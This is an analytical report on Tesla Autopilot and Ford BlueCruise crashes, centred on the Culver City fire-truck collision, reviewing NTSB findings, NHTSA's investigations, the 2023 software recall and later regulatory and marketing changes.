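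Before the San Antonio crash, the driver was looking back and forth between the road and the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise gave its first alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, so each brief glance restarted the count. The system had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he still hit a stationary car at about 75 mph. If an alert 8 seconds before impact did not restore his attention, an alert 41 seconds before impact at Culver City seems a weak safeguard.

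In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, speeding through a work zone and probably using her phone. The camera recorded her as looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators had another person sit in the same model of car and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system consistently classified him as looking at the windshield.

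Ford's system might not have alerted the Culver City driver in time either. If he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes, as he said, that glance three to four seconds before impact would have restarted a five-second count, and the next alert would have come after the crash. But if the passenger in the Prius was right that the driver was not watching the road, the system should have alerted him much earlier, unless he was holding a phone in his line of sight. Nobody knows which account is right, so it is unclear whether a camera would have prevented this crash.

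Better rules for driver-monitoring cameras would help. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, gives top marks only to systems that warn drivers who look away for three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the ten-second count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded this limit, because he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before his crash. In recommendation H-26-4, which replaces H-20-3 and H-20-4, the NTSB now asks NHTSA to require that all new Level 2 cars count accumulated glances and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

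### Tesla's fault or a fault of Level 2 systems

The Ford crashes make it hard to blame Tesla alone for the lapse in attention. Ford monitored drivers with cameras and limited hands-free driving to suitable roads, two safeguards the NTSB had urged other makers to adopt, but its drivers still stopped watching the road. In a study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using hands-on Level 2 systems triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

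Level 2 systems may not make up for this with fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars with only features such as collision warning and emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. This result gives some reason to doubt Tesla's claims about Autopilot, but it doesn't refute them because neither system was Autopilot.

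Design still makes a difference. In another IIHS study, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one maker to 52 percent for another, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more non-driving activities. Some systems let the driver steer a little without switching off, which makes lane-keeping less precise but keeps drivers more engaged. The Culver City driver described the opposite experience with Autopilot. The NTSB also considers Ford's combination of gaze and torque monitoring better than torque monitoring alone, despite its flaws.

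Crash counts do not show how much worse Tesla was, because they partly reflect its better reporting. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, about 85 percent of the total. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data the cars transmitted, while Ford's cars did not transmit whether their airbags had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum.

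The NTSB's wording suggests that it judged Tesla's monitoring more harshly than Ford's. It included Autopilot's design in the probable cause of the Culver City crash and listed it as a contributing factor at Williston and Mountain View. It criticised Ford's monitoring in its findings but did not include it in the probable cause of either Ford crash. For San Antonio, it instead listed the system's failure to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor, which it had not done for Culver City.

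### Requiring the car to brake

Torque sensors and cameras can both miss a distracted driver, so a further safeguard is to make the car stop by itself. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight and at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent a collision.

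The rule set a deadline of September 1, 2029 for most vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA moved to postpone it to September 1, 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes the change as a proposal and quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called it "an unnecessary delay".

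Installing automatic emergency braking is no longer the main problem. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to put it on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The Culver City Tesla had emergency braking, but it did not activate. FMVSS 127 is more demanding than the pledge because it sets a level of performance. The Tesla was traveling at 21 to 31 mph, well within the range where the rule requires a car to avoid a collision completely.

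Even so, a car that met the standard might not have stopped. NHTSA based the tests on three common types of rear-end crash. A system could presumably pass them and still have trouble with a fire truck parked at an angle and hidden until the vehicle ahead changes lanes.

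## What NHTSA's investigations of similar crashes showed

The NTSB named Autopilot's design as a cause of the Culver City crash, but only NHTSA could declare that design a defect. To do so, NHTSA had to accept that a car can be defective because of how people misuse it.

In 1975, a US federal appeals court held that a defect can include failures from abuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The case concerned truck wheels that General Motors said had broken because owners overloaded them. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of its first Autopilot investigation, cites the case for this principle. It also acknowledges that drivers do not always read their manuals, so manufacturers "have a responsibility to design with the inattentive driver in mind". The driver in the Culver City crash had never read his manual.

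### The first investigation, 2016 to 2017

NHTSA opened the first of these investigations, PE16-007, about seven weeks after the fatal crash near Williston, Florida. It covered 43,781 cars. NHTSA closed it in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

NHTSA did not dispute that misuse was foreseeable. It had ordered Tesla to disclose the kinds of misuse its engineers had considered, and learned that these included drivers who stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. But NHTSA judged that Tesla had dealt with the risk through its hands-off warnings and a "strikeout" added in September 2016, which disables Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver keeps ignoring alerts. A strikeout does not prevent a driver from answering each alert and then ceasing to watch the road again, as the Culver City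 driver apparently did.

Most of the crashes NHTSA reviewed had left the car and driver less than three seconds to react, which also counted in Tesla's favour. If most crashes really developed that fast, better monitoring of drivers' attention would have prevented fewer of them. Williston looked like an exception, because the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. NHTSA cited a General Motors study in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, and called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable".

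NHTSA also considered cut-outs to be beyond the driver-assistance technology of the time. According to its report, the camera's processing chip classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends. This may explain why a fire truck parked at an angle was hard to recognise.

The Culver City crash happened a year and three days after NHTSA closed the investigation.

### How typical Culver City was

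NHTSA opened another investigation of Autopilot, PE21-020, on August 13, 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The Culver City crash is the earliest. Together, the crashes injured 17 people and killed one.

In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which Fortune (2022) describes as the last stage before the agency seeks a recall or closes the matter. The upgrade document, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), states that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the design. This was the same principle as in the 1975 case, but NHTSA now doubted Tesla's safeguards and set out to examine whether Autopilot itself made drivers worse at supervising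 it.

By then, NHTSA had added six crashes to the list and dropped one because the car the Tesla hit was parked out of traffic with no lights on. The table compares the Culver City crash with all sixteen crashes on the revised list, which includes it.

| | Culver City | All sixteen crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Morning daylight | Mostly after dark, in the original list of eleven |
| Casualties | None | 15 injured, one killed |
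| Time visible | Truck in view for 3 to 4 s | Scene in view for 8 s on average, where video existed |
| Forward collision warning | 0.49 s before impact | Just before impact in most crashes |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate | Activated in about half |
| Evasive action | None | None from 5 to 2 s before impact, in the eleven with data |
| Hands on the wheel | No torque for the last 3 min 41 s | Hands detected in all eleven with data |

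The Culver City crash was a mild example. NHTSA gave no impact speeds for the sixteen crashes, but all of them happened on controlled-access highways, where cars usually travel much faster than the Tesla did that morning. The Culver City crash was also unusual because it happened in daylight, at 8:40 a.m. In October 2021, NHTSA asked about software updates Tesla had released to help its cars detect emergency lights in low light, but those updates would not obviously have helped in daylight.

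The difference in viewing time is probably smaller than it looks. NHTSA measured how long a driver could have seen the approach to the scene, including any lights or flares marking it. The Culver City figure covers only the time the truck itself was in view. The Culver City crash probably did not contribute to NHTSA's average, because its camera data was missing.

The emergency braking figures leave out any crash that the system prevented, because the list includes only cases that ended in a crash. In the half of those cases where emergency braking activated, it came on too late or too weakly to prevent the crash.

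### The puzzle of the hands

The last row of the table shows NHTSA's finding that, in every crash with available data, the driver's hands were on the wheel leading up to the impact. The NTSB found the opposite at Culver City. NHTSA did not identify the eleven crashes, so Culver City may be one of the five it left out for lack of data. But that would be odd, because Tesla had given the NTSB a detailed log of the crash. The two agencies may also have used different measures or time windows. Their documents do not reconcile the two findings.

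If the other drivers did have their hands on the wheel, their crashes are stronger evidence than Culver City that steering torque is a poor measure of attention. Only two of the drivers for whom NHTSA had logs received an alert within five minutes of the crash, and four received none during their final use of Autopilot. They passed Tesla's test of attention, yet none of them tried to avoid an obstacle that was in view for several seconds on average. A shorter alert timer would have alerted the Culver City driver, who failed that test, but not these drivers.

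NHTSA found a similar pattern in a larger group of 191 crashes, not limited to emergency scenes. It set aside 85 because of outside causes or inconclusive evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver had not responded adequately to what was happening on the road. Detailed logs existed for 43, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. Hand position is weaker evidence about whether drivers were paying attention, because a driver who looks up and sees a truck may well grab the wheel.

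### What NHTSA concluded in 2024

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, after reviewing 956 reported crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), sets aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. The remaining 467 fall into three groups:

- **211 frontal crashes**, in which the Tesla hit something in its path. The emergency-scene crashes belong here.
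- **145 losses of grip**, in which a car using Autosteer left the road in wet or otherwise slippery conditions.
- **111 accidental overrides**, in which the driver switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, often without realising it, and the car drifted off the road while the cruise control kept its speed.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

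| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds. This undercuts NHTSA's 2017 reasoning that long distractions were uncommon and that most crashes happened too quickly for attention to matter much. The two samples are not directly comparable, because the earlier one was limited to crashes that deployed airbags and included cases in which another vehicle hit the Tesla. Still, the Williston crash no longer looked like an exception. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, much as the Williston car had seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time.

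The Culver City crash belongs in the row for 2 to 5 seconds if the time is measured from when the fire truck came into view. Its driver had less time to react than most of the others, which makes the failure to avoid the crash somewhat more excusable.

The Culver City driver's failure to react was common in similar crashes. NHTSA could determine what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82 percent, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent the driver steered that late or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing engagement. The pattern appeared in every version of Tesla's hardware, including the newer hardware that Tesla had said handled cut-outs better than the Culver City car did.

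These percentages cannot show that Autopilot caused the inattention. NHTSA studied only crashes, so the data exclude drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time. Its closing summary also defines the frontal group as crashes in which an attentive driver had enough time to avoid or lessen the impact, which partly selects for late reactions. Distracted drivers without Autopilot also hit stopped vehicles. Comparing crash rates might have settled the question, but NHTSA considered Tesla's data too incomplete for that. It linked the inattention to Autopilot's design largely by comparing Autopilot with other makers' systems.

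### The comparison with other makers

NHTSA requested information from twelve other manufacturers in 2021, and also evaluated cars itself. It concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with a highly capable system that had few limits on its use.

NHTSA found that the risk came from combining weak driver monitoring with a capable system. Weak monitoring matters less in a car that helps only a little, because the driver has to keep steering, and a capable system is less risky if it requires the driver's attention. Autopilot steered competently for long stretches, was easy to switch on and rarely required drivers to show that they were watching the road. The Culver City driver's growing trust in Autopilot fits this account. NHTSA described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which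 led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

NHTSA's tests support the driver's complaint that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he held the wheel. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer, suspended lane-centering for a moment and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

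In 2017 NHTSA treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of its investigation, but in 2024 it criticised the name, writing that it suggests drivers are not in control and that other makers generally chose more modest terms such as "assist". This concern is reasonable for drivers in general, but it explains little about the Culver City crash, because the driver thought the name was wrong and knew the car could not drive itself.

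NHTSA's closing documents include no scores or test results for the other makers, which makes the comparison less convincing and leaves it hard to tell how much Tesla differed from them. Several competitors also relied on steering torque sensors, so the sensor alone cannot have made Tesla an outlier.

### The recall

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered all 2,031,220 cars it had equipped with Autopilot in the United States. The filing described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

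Tesla disagreed with the analysis behind the recall and said so in the defect notice, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). NHTSA's later statement that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" therefore overstates their agreement. Because Tesla filed the recall anyway, NHTSA did not have to defend its view of Autopilot in court. Foreseeable misuse counted as a defect in practice, but no judge ruled on whether it legally was one in this case.

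The recall required no visit to a dealer, since Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

1. An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
2. Stricter attention checks off the highway, as the car approaches traffic controls such as signals.
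3. Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
4. A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.
5. Larger alerts, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only.

Little of this would have changed the Culver City crash. The driver was on a highway in a Model S, Autopilot had been on for almost 14 minutes, and he had not overridden the steering. He might eventually have received the suspension, because frequent warnings can count toward a strikeout, but he had answered every alert that morning.

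An earlier hands-off warning would have been more relevant, but the recall may not have provided one for cars like the Culver City driver's, which had no cabin camera. When NHTSA tested cars with the camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

Some experts doubt that any such remedy would be enough. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face the road and still be mentally "a million miles away". On this view, the problem starts when the car takes over the steering and leaves the driver with too little to do.

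### The inquiry into the recall

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the day it closed EA22-002, to examine whether the software remedy had worked. The agency had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, covering all three earlier types: nine frontal crashes, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides.

Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed. Tesla had updated more than 1.8 million cars by its first report in May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), and some of them would have crashed even with a very good remedy. Nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how many miles the cars were driven before and after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures and for counts of hands-on-wheel warnings.

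NHTSA's objections to the remedy's design are stronger. Owners had to find the single-pull setting in a menu and turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes without making them part of the recall.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent of the total, so the remedy has had a chance to work. The query has now been open longer than the investigation that led to it. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list, still showed it as open in April 2026, and there is no sign that NHTSA has closed it since. NHTSA has also opened other cases, including *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million Teslas with the company's more capable supervised system.

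### The end of the Autopilot name in North America

California went further than NHTSA over the name "Autopilot". In December 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of the term to market its driver assistance was misleading and broke state law. The department gave Tesla 60 days to act or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla then stopped using the term in its California marketing.

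In January 2026 Tesla also removed Autosteer from all new Model 3 and Model Y cars. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* points out that California had not required this, and reports that Tesla did it to push buyers toward the Full Self-Driving package. Buyers who don't pay for that package get a car that controls its speed but leaves the steering to them. As a side effect, the basic car, at least, no longer has the combination that NHTSA had criticised.

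The change applies only to new cars in North America. AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) reports that existing owners keep Autopilot and that Tesla still includes it as standard on new cars in Europe.
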